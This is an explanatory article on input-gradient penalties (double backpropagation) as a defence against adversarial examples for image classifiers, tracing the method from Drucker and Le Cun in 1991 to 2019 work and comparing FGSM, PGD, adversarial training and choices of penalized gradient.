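# Double backpropagation and input-gradient penalties as a defence against adversarial examples

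## Input gradients, adversarial examples and the penalty that links them

An input-gradient penalty is a term added to a neural network's training loss that grows with the size of the loss's gradient with respect to the input. Training with it favours networks whose loss changes little when the input changes a little. Harris Drucker and Yann Le Cun introduced the idea in 1991, under the name double backpropagation, to make networks generalize better to new data. Researchers revived it between about 2015 and 2019, after finding that tiny, deliberately chosen changes to an image could make an accurate classifier give the wrong answer. A loss that hardly responds to small changes looked like a natural defence.

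### A classifier and its two gradients

MNIST is the standard collection of images of handwritten digits. Each image has 28 by 28 grey pixels, so a network that classifies the images takes as its input x a list of 784 numbers between 0 and 1. The network outputs ten scores, called logits, one per digit. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all ten.

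pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The network predicts the digit with the highest probability. The cross-entropy loss L(x, y) is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the true digit y. A probability of 0.9 for the true digit gives a loss of 0.105, a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6.

Training lowers this loss by adjusting the weights. Backpropagation works backwards through the network and computes the derivative of the loss with respect to every weight, and each weight then moves a little way against its derivative. These derivatives make up the weight gradient, which is computed with the image held fixed. The input gradient, g, is computed with the weights held fixed, and its entries describe how the loss would change if each pixel changed. It has 784 entries for an MNIST digit and 3,072 for an image from CIFAR-10, a set of small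 colour photographs in ten classes (32 by 32 pixels, three colour channels). Computing g only requires extending the usual backward pass slightly, through the first layer to the pixels.

A single-layer network shows how the input gradient g relates to the weight gradient. Let the logits be z = Wx + b, and let e be the vector with a 1 at the true class and 0 elsewhere. The weight gradient is (p − e)xᵀ and the input gradient is Wᵀ(p − e). Both contain the prediction error p − e, but the input gradient multiplies it by the weights. Training can therefore make g smaller by changing W, and an input-gradient penalty relies on this.

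### How small changes add up

In the broadest sense, an adversarial example is any input designed to make a model answer wrongly. This definition is awkward to use because a person has to judge the right answer for every candidate. Most research relies on a narrower definition, which Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) set out in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. Given an image x that the model classifies correctly, an adversarial example is an input x′ that the model puts in a different class and whose distance from x, ‖x′ − x‖, is at most the perturbation budget ε. The definition assumes that no change within the budget alters what the image really shows, which is false for some of the budgets in common use.

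A budget is meaningful only if its norm is specified. The l-infinity norm of a change is the largest change to any single pixel. The l2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the l1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. Shifting every pixel of an MNIST digit by 0.1 produces a change with an l-infinity norm of 0.1, an l2 norm of 2.8 and an l1 norm of 78.4.

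For a small change δ, calculus gives a first-order estimate of the new loss:

L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + g · δ

Suppose that all 784 entries of g have size 0.01, some positive and some negative. Changing one pixel by 0.1 then changes the loss by only 0.001. But an attacker who can change every pixel by up to 0.1 will brighten the pixels with positive entries and darken the others, so that each pixel adds 0.001 to the loss, for a total of 784 × 0.001 = 0.784. If the right digit had a probability of 0.9 before, it now has about 0.41. The other digits share the remaining 0.59, and the prediction changes if one of them has more than 0.41.

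A random change of the same size has almost no effect. If a coin toss decides whether each pixel goes up or down by 0.1, the 784 contributions of plus or minus 0.001 mostly cancel. Their sum has mean zero and standard deviation 0.001 × √784 = 0.028. The probability of the right digit would typically end up between 0.875 and 0.925.

This account of adversarial examples comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). It showed that linear models have the same weakness, which earlier explanations had blamed on the extreme non-linearity of deep networks. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, a worst-case change of ε per input shifts the output by εmn, which grows with n even though the change to each input does not. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier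 and colleagues, 2019) corrected the growth rate to the square root of n, because standard initialization makes the weights smaller as the number of inputs rises. It proved this for a wide class of networks at the start of training and found in experiments that the dependence on n survived ordinary training. On that estimate, an untrained network for images with four times as many pixels is about twice as vulnerable.

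### Attacks, defences and two kinds of accuracy

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in the same paper, turns the arithmetic above into an attack:

x′ = x + ε · sign(g)

The fast gradient sign method needs one gradient and takes one step. For logistic regression, a linear model with two classes, that step is exactly the worst change that an l-infinity budget allows. In a test on telling 3s from 7s, a step of 0.25 raised the model's error from 1.6% to 99%.

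In a deep network g changes along the way, so one long step can go wrong. Projected gradient descent (PGD) instead takes many short steps of size α, recomputes the gradient before each one, and moves any pixel that leaves the budget back to its edge. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) made it the reference attack in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. On MNIST they used 40 steps of 0.01 within a budget of 0.3, from a random starting point. They also restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around single images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, which led them to conjecture that no other attack using only gradients would do much better.

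Both methods need the gradient of the model under attack. An attack with that access is called a white-box attack. An attacker without it can compute the perturbation on another model and apply it to the target, which is called a transfer attack. Transfer attacks work surprisingly often because examples that fool one model tend to fool others trained on the same data. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017) noted this in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, which revived double backpropagation as a defence.

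The main alternative to an input-gradient penalty is adversarial training, or training on inputs that an attack has perturbed. Goodfellow and colleagues averaged the loss on clean images and on FGSM images. On MNIST, with a step of 0.25, this cut the error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of plus or minus 0.25 on every pixel only reduced it to 86.2%, probably because the effects of random changes mostly cancel out across pixels. Mądry and colleagues posed a min-max problem, in which the weights minimize the highest loss that any change within the budget can produce, averaged over the data. In practice they used PGD to search for that highest loss at every training step.

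Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. Robust accuracy depends heavily on the attack, as the results for one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues show. The l-infinity budget throughout is 8 of the 255 steps on the pixel scale.

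| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unmodified images | 87.3% |
| White-box FGSM | 56.1% |
| White-box PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| White-box PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |
| PGD, 7 steps, transferred from a second adversarially trained copy | 64.2% |
| PGD, 7 steps, transferred from a copy with ordinary training | 86.0% |

This network would have seemed nearly immune if tested only with transfer attacks from an ordinary model. Any attack can miss adversarial examples, so measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true value, and stronger attacks can only lower the measurement. Current work therefore adds AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks, one of which uses no gradients. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports results under FGSM, PGD with 20 and 100 steps, and AutoAttack, which it describes as widely considered the most reliable benchmark.

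Without a defence, robust accuracy is close to zero at an attack budget of 8/255. In *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019), Finlay and Oberman trained an ordinary CIFAR-10 network whose error rate was 4.36% on clean images, 70.82% under attack at 2/255 and 98.94% at 8/255. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, ran AutoAttack against their own undefended network, and its accuracy fell from 91.67% on clean images to 6.46% at 2/255 and 0.00% at 8/255. The two studies used different networks as well as different attacks, so the gap between their results at 2/255 does not measure the strength of AutoAttack alone. Defended models are far more robust but less accurate on clean images. The robust CIFAR-10 models that *VanillaBench* (2026) compares keep 27–64% accuracy under AutoAttack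 at 8/255 and have clean accuracy of 82–94%, while the best ordinary model reaches 99.44% on clean images.

### What the budgets look like

Three l-infinity budgets recur in the experiments on input-gradient penalties: 0.3 on MNIST, and 2/255 and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. All three assume pixels on a scale from 0 to 1, so the CIFAR-10 budgets are about 0.008 and 0.031. Some papers keep the scale from 0 to 255 and write 8/255 as 8. The 8/255 budget is still the default on CIFAR-10 in 2026.

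A change of 0.3 per pixel is easy to see, but almost all MNIST pixels are either ink or blank, so a digit stays legible when the background turns blotchy and the strokes fade. Goodfellow and colleagues gave the same reason for using 0.25. Beyond 0.5 the test becomes meaningless because, as Mądry and colleagues pointed out, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey.

Changes well below 0.5 can also alter the digit people see, though. Tramèr and colleagues searched for such changes and showed the resulting images to 40 evaluators. At a budget of 0.3, at least 70% of the evaluators agreed on a different digit for 21% of the images altered by an automated method and 26% of those edited by hand. At 0.4, the figures were 37% and 88%. A classifier with perfect robust accuracy at 0.3 would have to keep the original label on every image altered within that budget, even where most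 evaluators saw a different digit.

On photographs, a change of 2/255 is nearly invisible, but one of 8/255 is not. Redgrave and Czajka asked 330 people whether bird photographs of 224 by 224 pixels had been altered. People did poorly at the smallest budgets, were right more often than not at 4/255, and succeeded over 80% of the time at 8/255. CIFAR-10 images are far smaller, so these rates may not carry over. Robust accuracy also depends on whether people misread the altered picture, not on whether they notice the change. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) tested this on CIFAR-10 in a small study with three people and the language model GPT-4. They labelled the 2,629 test images that the study's best model got wrong under AutoAttack, and their average accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked versions than on the clean ones. The study classed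 727 of the attacked images as invalid, so even at 8/255, 100% robust accuracy is the wrong target. Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier work in which noise of 25/255 reliably fooled human labellers on CIFAR-10, so aiming for robustness to changes that large is hopeless.

### The penalized objective

In its commonest form, the loss with an input-gradient penalty is

L(x, y) + λ‖∇ₓL(x, y)‖²

where ∇ₓL is the input gradient g, the norm is l2, and the penalty weight λ sets how much a small gradient counts against a good fit. To first order, a perturbation δ changes the loss by g · δ, and no δ within the budget can make that product larger than ε times a norm of g. Shrinking g during training therefore shrinks the most that any small perturbation can add to the loss.

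In the example with 784 entries of size 0.01, the squared l2 norm of g is 0.0784, so with λ = 1 the penalty adds 0.0784 to the loss. If training halves every entry, the penalty falls to 0.0196, and the largest first-order increase in the loss from an l-infinity change of 0.1 to the input falls from 0.784 to 0.392.

Ross and Doshi-Velez trained with the objective as written above. Finlay and Oberman put λ/2 in front of the squared norm, so their λ = 1 corresponds to λ = 0.5 in Ross and Doshi-Velez's notation. Against l-infinity attacks, they penalize the l1 norm of the gradient because it determines the largest first-order increase in the loss. Values of λ from different papers can't be compared without checking both the scaling and the norm.

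The penalty depends on the weights through the input gradient g, so minimizing it requires differentiating g with respect to the weights. This takes a second backward pass, which gives double backpropagation its name. The first-order argument holds only where the loss is approximately linear around x. A network can have a small gradient at the image itself while its loss rises steeply nearby, and gradient-based attacks may then fail even though adversarial examples exist within the budget. This is called gradient masking, and it makes a small gradient alone weak evidence of robustness.

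## From better generalization in 1991 to adversarial defence in 2019

Harris Drucker and Yann Le Cun proposed double backpropagation to help networks generalize, not to defend against attacks, and tested it on character recognition. Two slightly different scans of the same letter should get the same label, but a network trained on only one of them may misread the other. In *Improving generalization performance in character recognition*, Drucker and Le Cun (1991) therefore trained the network to minimize how much a small change in its input changes its output. They presented the method at a workshop in Princeton in the autumn of 1991, and a journal article followed a year later.

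### The two-term energy

Drucker and Le Cun called the training loss an energy. They added to the usual energy a second term that depends on the Jacobian J, the table of derivatives of every output with respect to every input value. The usual energy was the quadratic loss, half the squared distance between the network's output y and its target t. Apart from constant factors, which only rescale λ, the total is

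½‖y − t‖² + λ‖Jᵀ(y − t)‖²

The vector Jᵀ(y − t) is the input gradient g of the quadratic loss, so this is an input-gradient penalty as defined in the previous section, with a different loss.

Because the input gradient contains the factor y − t, the penalty shrinks on examples that the network already fits well. If two training examples have the same Jacobian but errors of 0.5 and 0.05, the second has a gradient ten times smaller and a penalty a hundred times smaller. Seck, Loosli and Canu (2019), in *L1-norm double backpropagation adversarial defense*, trace this warning and its remedy, a large λ, to the 1992 article. They suggest that another loss might avoid the problem. Cross-entropy does not, because its input gradient contains the prediction error p − e, which also shrinks as the fit improves.

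The 1992 derivation covers networks with one hidden layer, as Etmann (2019), in *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation*, points out. In such a network the input passes through first-layer weights V, then through neurons with an S-shaped response such as tanh, then through second-layer weights W. The chain rule gives

g = VᵀDWᵀ(y − t)

where the diagonal matrix D holds the slope of each hidden neuron at the current input. Training can shrink this product by making the weights smaller. It can also do so by pushing the neurons to the flat ends of their S-curves, where the slopes in D are close to zero, and that would be a bad bargain. The neuron tanh(10x) has a slope of 0.10 at x = 0.3, against 0.92 for the neuron tanh(x), so a penalty at that point favours the first. But moving x from 0.3 to −0.3 swings the output of tanh(10x) from 0.995 to −0.995, while tanh(x) only goes from 0.29 to −0.29.

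In *Improving generalization performance using double backpropagation*, Drucker and Le Cun (1992) found that the method produced smaller weights than ordinary backpropagation, so the neurons spent more time in their linear region, the middle of the S-curve. This gives more robustness than the penalty alone guarantees, because where neurons respond linearly, the first-order argument for robustness also holds for somewhat larger changes to the input.

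The article reports significant improvement with different architectures and on different test sets, especially for architectures that had already performed very well with ordinary backpropagation. The gain was therefore not limited to badly chosen networks. However, the networks were small by later standards, with at most two hidden layers according to Varga, Csiszárik and Zombori (2017) in *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models*.

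LeCun's website from the early 2000s comes closer to the later use as an adversarial defence. There he described the benefit as smoother functions, and hence robustness to small distortions of the input. In character recognition, these distortions arise by accident from the pen or scanner and are not chosen to do the most damage.

### Noise, weight decay and flat minima

Other researchers also tried to reduce overfitting, in which a network memorizes its training points, by controlling derivatives. *Curvature-driven Smoothing in Back-propagation Neural Networks* (1992) used a loss that depended on both the network's function and its derivatives, and a single number controlled the loss's properties. LeCun later worked with Patrice Simard and others on Tangent Prop, which constrains the derivative only along directions that the designer chooses. For example, if the designer chooses the direction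 in which the pixels change when an image rotates slightly, the network learns to ignore small rotations but can still respond to other changes.

Practitioners already had a simpler trick, which was to add random noise to the inputs during training. Christopher Bishop showed in 1995, in *Training with noise is equivalent to Tikhonov regularization*, how closely it is related to a derivative penalty. (Tikhonov regularization is a general name for penalties that favour smooth functions.) Suppose the noise has mean zero and a small variance σ² in each input value, independently of the others. Averaged over the noise, the loss becomes approximately

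L(x) + (σ²/2) Σᵢ ∂²L/∂xᵢ²

The first derivatives drop out because positive and negative noise cancel. The second derivatives remain, and since they have no lower bound, minimizing this expression directly could cause trouble in training. For the quadratic loss, each second derivative is a sum of squared first derivatives of the outputs plus a second part, which contains second derivatives of the outputs, each multiplied by an error y − t. With a very large data set, the best output at x is the average of the targets there, so the errors average to zero and the second part vanishes. Noise training then adds σ²/2 times the sum of the squared entries of the Jacobian, which is never negative.

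Bishop's penalty applies to the input gradient of the outputs, while Drucker and Le Cun's applies to the input gradient of the loss. For a network with a single weight, y = wx, training with input noise adds σ²w²/2 to the loss, and double backpropagation adds λw²(wx − t)². The noise term pushes w towards zero even on examples that the network fits perfectly, where the double backpropagation term is zero.

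With cross-entropy, noise training amounts to an input-gradient penalty with λ = σ²/2 if the network's probabilities match the true frequencies of the labels at x, because the noise term then equals σ²/2 times the average of ‖g‖² over those labels. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per pixel corresponds to λ = 0.005. Matching λ = 1 would take a standard deviation of 1.4, which is more than the whole range from black to white, and the small-noise approximation fails long before that. An explicit penalty can therefore constrain the gradient much more strongly than noise can.

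Finlay and Oberman drew on this link in 2019 and expected gradient-penalized models to be about as robust as models built for randomized smoothing. That defence trains a model on noisy images, then averages its predictions over tens of thousands of noisy copies of each test image.

At the end of the 1990s, Flake and Pearlmutter's *Differentiating Functions of the Jacobian with Respect to the Weights* described double backpropagation as an elegant combination of noise training and weight decay, the usual penalty on the size of the weights. Small weights and small derivatives are equivalent in a linear model, but a nonlinear network can have one without the other, as the two tanh neurons show. Double backpropagation penalizes the derivatives directly and computes the penalty exactly, without the random samples that noise training needs.

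Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber's search for flat minima, from the same decade, is more distantly related. A minimum of the training loss is flat if the weights can move some way from it without raising the error much. Such weights need little precision, which the theory behind the search links to good generalization. *Flat Minima* uses second derivatives of the loss, computed efficiently enough that the method takes the same order of computation as ordinary backpropagation. Seck and colleagues describe this as a later use of double backpropagation. It uses the same technique as an input-gradient penalty, but to limit the effect of changes to the weights rather than to the image.

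### Why the method lay idle

Varga and colleagues give a mostly technical explanation. Drucker and Le Cun had to derive the gradients by hand, and their hardware was slow. By 2017 the full penalty could be written in one statement in TensorFlow, Google's neural network library, and it worked on networks hundreds of layers deep without excessive extra computation. Etmann agrees that automatic differentiation, in which software works out the derivatives, made the method trivial to implement.

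Flake and Pearlmutter published a general algorithm, J-prop, which computes the exact weight gradient of input-gradient penalties with a constant multiple of the computation needed for an ordinary gradient. It covers any twice-differentiable feedforward network and includes double backpropagation and Tangent Prop as special cases. Implementing it takes little more than one extra variable for each variable in the ordinary algorithm. Etmann wrote twenty years later that no valid and general description of double backpropagation existed. That is fair for networks of ReLU neurons, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged, because they are not differentiable at zero and so break J-prop's assumption. J-prop did cover the smooth networks of the 1990s.

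Researchers had algorithms for training with Jacobian penalties but little evidence that the penalties helped. Flake and Pearlmutter called the evidence that they improved generalization or sped up training "anecdotal". Their own demonstration showed only that the algorithm worked. They trained a network with ten hidden neurons on 100 values of a function's derivative and none of the function itself, and it learned the derivative accurately but the function poorly.

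When Varga and colleagues returned to the original question of clean accuracy, they found that input-gradient penalties consistently improved image classification, with the largest gains when training data were scarce. This suggests another reason the method was neglected, though that is an inference and none of these papers states it. Weight decay and noise also reduced overfitting and needed no new derivations, and overfitting became less of a problem as data sets grew. Until adversarial examples were discovered, nobody had a problem for which the size of the input gradient was the obvious thing to control.

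The literature had also become hard to search. Varga and colleagues thought the idea was their own until they gradually found earlier versions, which seldom cited one another. They counted at least four independent rediscoveries besides theirs.

Related penalties appeared elsewhere in the meantime. In 2011 Salah Rifai and colleagues introduced the contractive auto-encoder. An auto-encoder learns to compress an input into a code and rebuild the input from it, and the contractive kind penalizes the Jacobian of the code so that similar inputs get similar codes. In 2017 Ishaan Gulrajani and colleagues added an input-gradient penalty to the training of generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and a second one, the critic, learns to tell them from real ones. Penalizing the critic's input gradient stabilizes the training. Varga and colleagues took their idea from this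 penalty.

### The return as a defence

The first paper on adversarial examples in deep networks appeared in 2013. The next year, Shixiang Gu and Luca Rigazio tried to defend against them by penalizing the Jacobian one layer at a time, which avoided computing it for the whole network. Chunchuan Lyu and colleagues proposed a family of penalties on the input gradient of the loss in 2015. Nicolas Papernot and colleagues mentioned double backpropagation in their 2016 paper on defensive distillation, which trains a network on the softened probabilities of an earlier one. They doubted that double backpropagation would work as a defence because it constrains the network only very close to the training examples.

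The idea reappeared in several slightly different forms in 2017. Jure Sokolić and colleagues penalized the Jacobian of the output probabilities, still to improve generalization. Matthias Hein and Maksym Andriushchenko wanted to guarantee robustness formally, so they penalized large Jacobians to lower the network's Lipschitz constant, the fastest rate at which its output can change with its input. Alexander Ororbia and colleagues rediscovered Drucker and Le Cun's formula and named it DataGrad. According to Varga and colleagues, Ororbia's group approximated the formula without second derivatives, by searching for an adversarial version of each training image and penalizing the difference in loss between the two.

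Ross and Doshi-Velez posted their preprint in November 2017 and published it in 2018. They arrived at the penalty through work on explaining a model's decisions. An earlier objective of theirs penalized the gradient of the predictions with respect to input features that experts had marked as irrelevant, to keep the model from relying on them. Double backpropagation extends this penalty to every input feature and applies it to the loss for the true label. Their version used cross-entropy instead of the quadratic loss and computed the second derivatives exactly.

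They systematically compared gradient-penalized networks with undefended, distilled and adversarially trained ones on three data sets and against several attacks. They also ran a small study that asked people whether the altered images still looked like their original class. Some attacks on penalized networks changed a digit so that people, too, read it as a different one.

Ross and Doshi-Velez wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had yet analysed double backpropagation as a defence. *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (2018) qualifies this in a fuller survey, which lists Gu and Rigazio as predecessors and Hein and Andriushchenko as working on a related objective at the same time. It credits such papers with stronger theoretical explanations of why the penalty helps. It also cites Aditi Raghunathan and colleagues, who in 2018 minimized an upper bound on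 vulnerability that depends on the largest gradient anywhere in a ball around each training input. This bound is relevant to Papernot's doubt because it covers a region around each example, not just the example itself.

The preprint by Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, from 2018 and published in 2019, tied the penalty to adversarial training. An FGSM step of size ε raises the loss, to first order, by ε times the l1 norm of the input gradient. Averaging the clean loss and the FGSM loss, as Goodfellow and colleagues did, therefore gives approximately

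½L(x) + ½(L(x) + ε‖g‖₁) = L(x) + (ε/2)‖g‖₁

For small budgets, training on FGSM examples is a form of input-gradient penalty, with its weight set by the attack size. The two defences differ in their higher-order terms, and the difference can be considerable at large budgets.

Seck and colleagues combined the two in 2019. Because double backpropagation weakens on well-classified examples, they penalized the gradient of every output instead of the gradient of the loss, using the l1 norm. They applied the penalty at both the training image and its FGSM version, reasoning that outputs that are nearly flat at both points can hardly change in between. But their inequality involves the largest gradient anywhere on the segment between the two images, which can be large even when the gradients at both ends are small. They concluded that the penalty alone was insufficient and that its promise lay in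 combination with adversarial training.

Finlay and Oberman took up the penalty a few months later and judged the experimental evidence for it to be mixed. The penalty had not yet matched adversarial training with multi-step attacks. They proved lower bounds, based on the gradient and the linearization error, on how much a given image must change to fool a model. They also replaced the second backward pass with a finite difference, an estimate from the loss at two nearby points, to scale the method to ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Several earlier defences built on small gradients had turned out to rely on gradient masking, and other researchers had become sceptical of the approach. Finlay and Oberman therefore also attacked their models with methods that use no gradients.

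## Which gradient to penalize

An input-gradient penalty requires choosing what to differentiate. Drucker and Le Cun differentiated the loss for the true label. Ross and Doshi-Velez did the same in their main experiments, but also tried the cross-entropy against a uniform label, which gives every class the same probability, and called this penalty "certainty sensitivity". Seck and colleagues differentiated each of the network's outputs separately. Etmann writes all of these gradients as Jᵀv, where J has a row for each output and a column for each input value, and the vector v weights the outputs. The choice of v determines which training images the penalty acts on.

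### How confidence shrinks the loss gradient

For a classifier that ends in a softmax, let J be the matrix of derivatives of the logits z with respect to the input. The label vector, called e in the single-layer example, is y here, and t is the true class. The cross-entropy loss is then

L = −zₜ + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The derivative of the second term with respect to logit k is exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), which is the predicted probability pₖ. The first term subtracts 1 for the true class. The derivatives of the loss with respect to the logits therefore form the vector p − y, and the chain rule gives the input gradient:

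g = Jᵀ(p − y)

Varga and colleagues concluded from this formula that double backpropagation is itself a penalty on the logit Jacobian, weighted by the prediction error. The entries of p − y sum to zero, because p and y each sum to 1, so the formula also has the form

g = Σ pₖ ∇ₓ(zₖ − zₜ), summed over the wrong classes k

Each wrong class contributes to the input gradient the slope of the gap between its logit and the true class's logit, multiplied by its probability. These probabilities add up to 1 − pₜ, so the input gradient is 1 − pₜ times a weighted average of the slopes. For given slopes, it shrinks as the network becomes more confident in the true class.

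Suppose that the average slope has an l2 norm of 2. If the true class has a probability of 0.9, then ‖g‖ is 0.2 and the squared penalty is 0.04. At a probability of 0.99, ‖g‖ is 0.02 and the squared penalty is 0.0004. The logits are equally steep in both cases, but the penalty is a hundred times smaller. The cross-entropy falls only about tenfold, from 0.105 to 0.010, so with λ = 1 the penalty drops from 38% of the loss to 4%. An image that the network gets badly wrong, with pₜ = 0.1, has a penalty of 3.24, as much as 8,100 images at 0.99. (If the penalty is the norm itself and not its square, it falls in step with the cross-entropy and stays at about twice its size.)

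### Why Seck and colleagues penalized the outputs

The penalty that Seck and colleagues added to the loss is

λ Σᵢ Σⱼ |∂fᵢ/∂xⱼ|

where fᵢ is output i of the network and xⱼ is input value j. To first order, an FGSM step of size ε changes output i by at most ε times the inner sum. The prediction error does not appear in the expression, so in the example above a slope of 2 would count as much at a probability of 0.99 as at 0.9.

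Fading is also a concern because training can lower the loss-gradient penalty without making the classifier any harder to fool. Suppose a linear classifier with two classes gives the true class a probability pₜ of 0.9. The gap between the two logits is 2.20, and if that gap has slope 2, the decision boundary is 2.20 / 2 = 1.10 away in the l2 norm. Doubling every weight and bias doubles both the gap and the slope, so the boundary stays where it was. But pₜ rises to 0.988, and the squared penalty falls from 0.04 to 0.0024, a factor of about 17.

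In Ross and Doshi-Velez's tests of defensive distillation on MNIST, the loss gradients of distilled networks were so close to zero that they underflowed, and FGSM usually left the images unchanged. Images perturbed for other models still fooled these networks.

Penalizing the gradients of the outputs avoids the fading only if the outputs are logits. Since L = −log pₜ, the gradient of the true class's probability is −pₜ g, where g is the loss gradient. At pₜ = 0.99 it is almost exactly as small as g. At pₜ = 0.01, when the network is confidently wrong, it is only a hundredth the size of g, although such images need the most correction. The gradients of the other probabilities also shrink when the network is confident, whether it is right or wrong. *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of robustness to random perturbations, gives the matrix that converts logit derivatives into probability derivatives,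 diag(p) − ppᵀ, and all of its entries approach zero as one probability approaches 1. Seck and colleagues do not specify whether their outputs are logits or probabilities.

Their runs with adversarial training used a cheaper version, which adds up the gradients of all the outputs before taking absolute values:

λ Σⱼ |Σᵢ ∂fᵢ/∂xⱼ|

The gradient of the summed outputs takes only one backward pass to compute, but opposite slopes cancel. If brightening a pixel raises the logit for 3 by 0.5 and lowers the logit for 8 by 0.5, the pixel adds nothing to the penalty, even though this is the sort of change that turns an 8 into a 3. With softmax probabilities, which always sum to 1, the penalty would be zero for every image. Accuracy in these runs did vary with λ, so the outputs were presumably logits. *ROAD* (2026) describes the same flaw in penalizing the gradient of the average logit when training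 critic networks, which score a generator's output. *ROAD* penalizes the full Jacobian instead.

### Cost and vulnerable examples

The loss is a single number, so one extra backward pass computes its input gradient. The full Jacobian needs one pass per output, and Etmann notes that this multiplies the running time of double backpropagation by the number of classes. MNIST and CIFAR-10 have 10 classes, and ImageNet has 1,000.

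Random projection removes most of this difference if the penalty is the squared Frobenius norm, the sum of the squared entries of J. If r is a random vector with one independent standard normal entry per logit, the average of ‖Jᵀr‖² over r equals the squared Frobenius norm. Jᵀr is the input gradient of the scalar r · z, so computing it takes one backward pass. Varga and colleagues penalized this quantity in 2017. *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization* (2018) applied the Frobenius norm as an adversarial defence, and *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* (2019) combined it with random projections. A single projection per training step suppresses the Jacobian effectively, according to *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness* (2019).

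The entrywise l1 penalty of Seck and colleagues has no such shortcut, so *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* prefers the Frobenius norm. It notes that the l1 sum is at least as large as the Frobenius norm and at most √(IC) times as large, where I is the number of input values and C the number of classes. For MNIST the factor is √7,840, or about 89, so a small Frobenius norm limits the l1 sum only loosely.

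The better argument for penalizing the loss gradient is that it shrinks as the model becomes more confident in the correct class, so the penalty acts mainly on images near the decision boundary. In the linear example with a slope of 2, an image at a probability of 0.9 lies 1.10 from the boundary, and one at 0.99 lies 2.30 away. An attacker needs a change about twice as large to flip the second image, so it seems sensible to concentrate the penalty on the first.

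Measurements on ImageNet partly support this. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, computed the l1 norm of the loss gradient for three adversarially trained networks. It averaged between 7 and 12 on images that the networks still classified correctly after a ten-step PGD attack, and between 76 and 87 on the rest. But the rest includes images that the network misclassified before the attack, where 1 − pₜ is bound to be large. For one network, the rest made up 41% of all images, and 23% of all images were misclassified before the attack. So the comparison shows that the loss gradient is large on errors, but it is weaker evidence that the gradient identifies correct predictions that an attack can change.

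A logit penalty also restricts changes that have no effect on the prediction. If brightening a pixel raises all ten logits by the same amount, the probabilities stay the same, but every entry in that column of J adds to the penalty. A logit penalty does not measure the distance to the boundary either. Halving every weight and bias in the linear example cuts the squared logit slopes to a quarter without moving the boundary. Only the resulting rise in cross-entropy, from 0.105 to 0.288, discourages training from lowering the penalty this way.

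### Comparisons of penalty targets

Ross and Doshi-Velez compared several targets on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, while varying λ. Each variant replaces the true label with another target distribution q, so the input gradient becomes Jᵀ(p − q), which still takes one backward pass.

For certainty sensitivity, q is 1/K for each of the K classes. The penalty is zero when the network gives every class the same probability, and it grows with confidence. With ten classes and the remaining probability spread evenly over the wrong ones, the l2 norm of p − q rises from 0.84 at a probability of 0.9 to 0.94 at 0.99, while the norm of p − y falls from 0.105 to 0.0105. Certainty sensitivity therefore acts most strongly on images where the loss gradient is small. An objective from Ross's earlier work on explanations penalizes the gradient of the sum of all log-probabilities, which is the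 same penalty apart from a constant factor. *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* reports that this sum trained slightly more stably than the log-probability of the predicted class alone, perhaps because the predicted class changes abruptly at a decision boundary.

On SVHN, penalizing the loss gradient gave slightly better accuracy under FGSM than penalizing certainty sensitivity, but the results were sometimes more sensitive to λ. Penalizing certainty sensitivity sometimes destabilized training, most visibly at λ = 10. Ross and Doshi-Velez also took q from a second network, dividing its logits by 50 to soften the softmax, and this did about as well as using the true label. Setting q to the network's own prediction p seemed to have no effect. This may be because the software treats q as a constant, which makes p − q, and therefore the penalty, zero for every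 image.

Ross and Doshi-Velez kept the loss gradient because it "provided the best robustness". This is modest evidence for a general rule, since the comparison covers one data set and one single-step attack, and the advantage was slight. They left penalties on logits to future work, so the comparison does not settle the dispute with Seck and colleagues. Their study of human judgements used models trained with certainty sensitivity, so its findings are not direct evidence about the loss-gradient models in their accuracy tests.

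Varga and colleagues compared the loss-gradient penalty with logit penalties, but only on clean accuracy. Each result below is the average of ten runs with 2,000 training images.

| Penalty | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.39% | 55.63% |
| Loss gradient | 97.89% | 57.45% |
| Random projection of the logit Jacobian | 97.79% | 59.24% |

The loss gradient did best on MNIST and the random projection on CIFAR-10. The best λ was much larger for the loss gradient than for the projection (50 against 0.03 on MNIST, and 1 against 0.003 on CIFAR-10), which is consistent with the loss gradient vanishing as the network fits the training set. Varga and colleagues found that the loss gradient also needed more careful tuning, probably for the same reason, and they suspected that this sensitivity held it back on CIFAR-10. When they penalized the full Jacobian on MNIST, using the logits worked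 slightly better than using the probabilities (97.76% against 97.63%), but the difference was not statistically significant.

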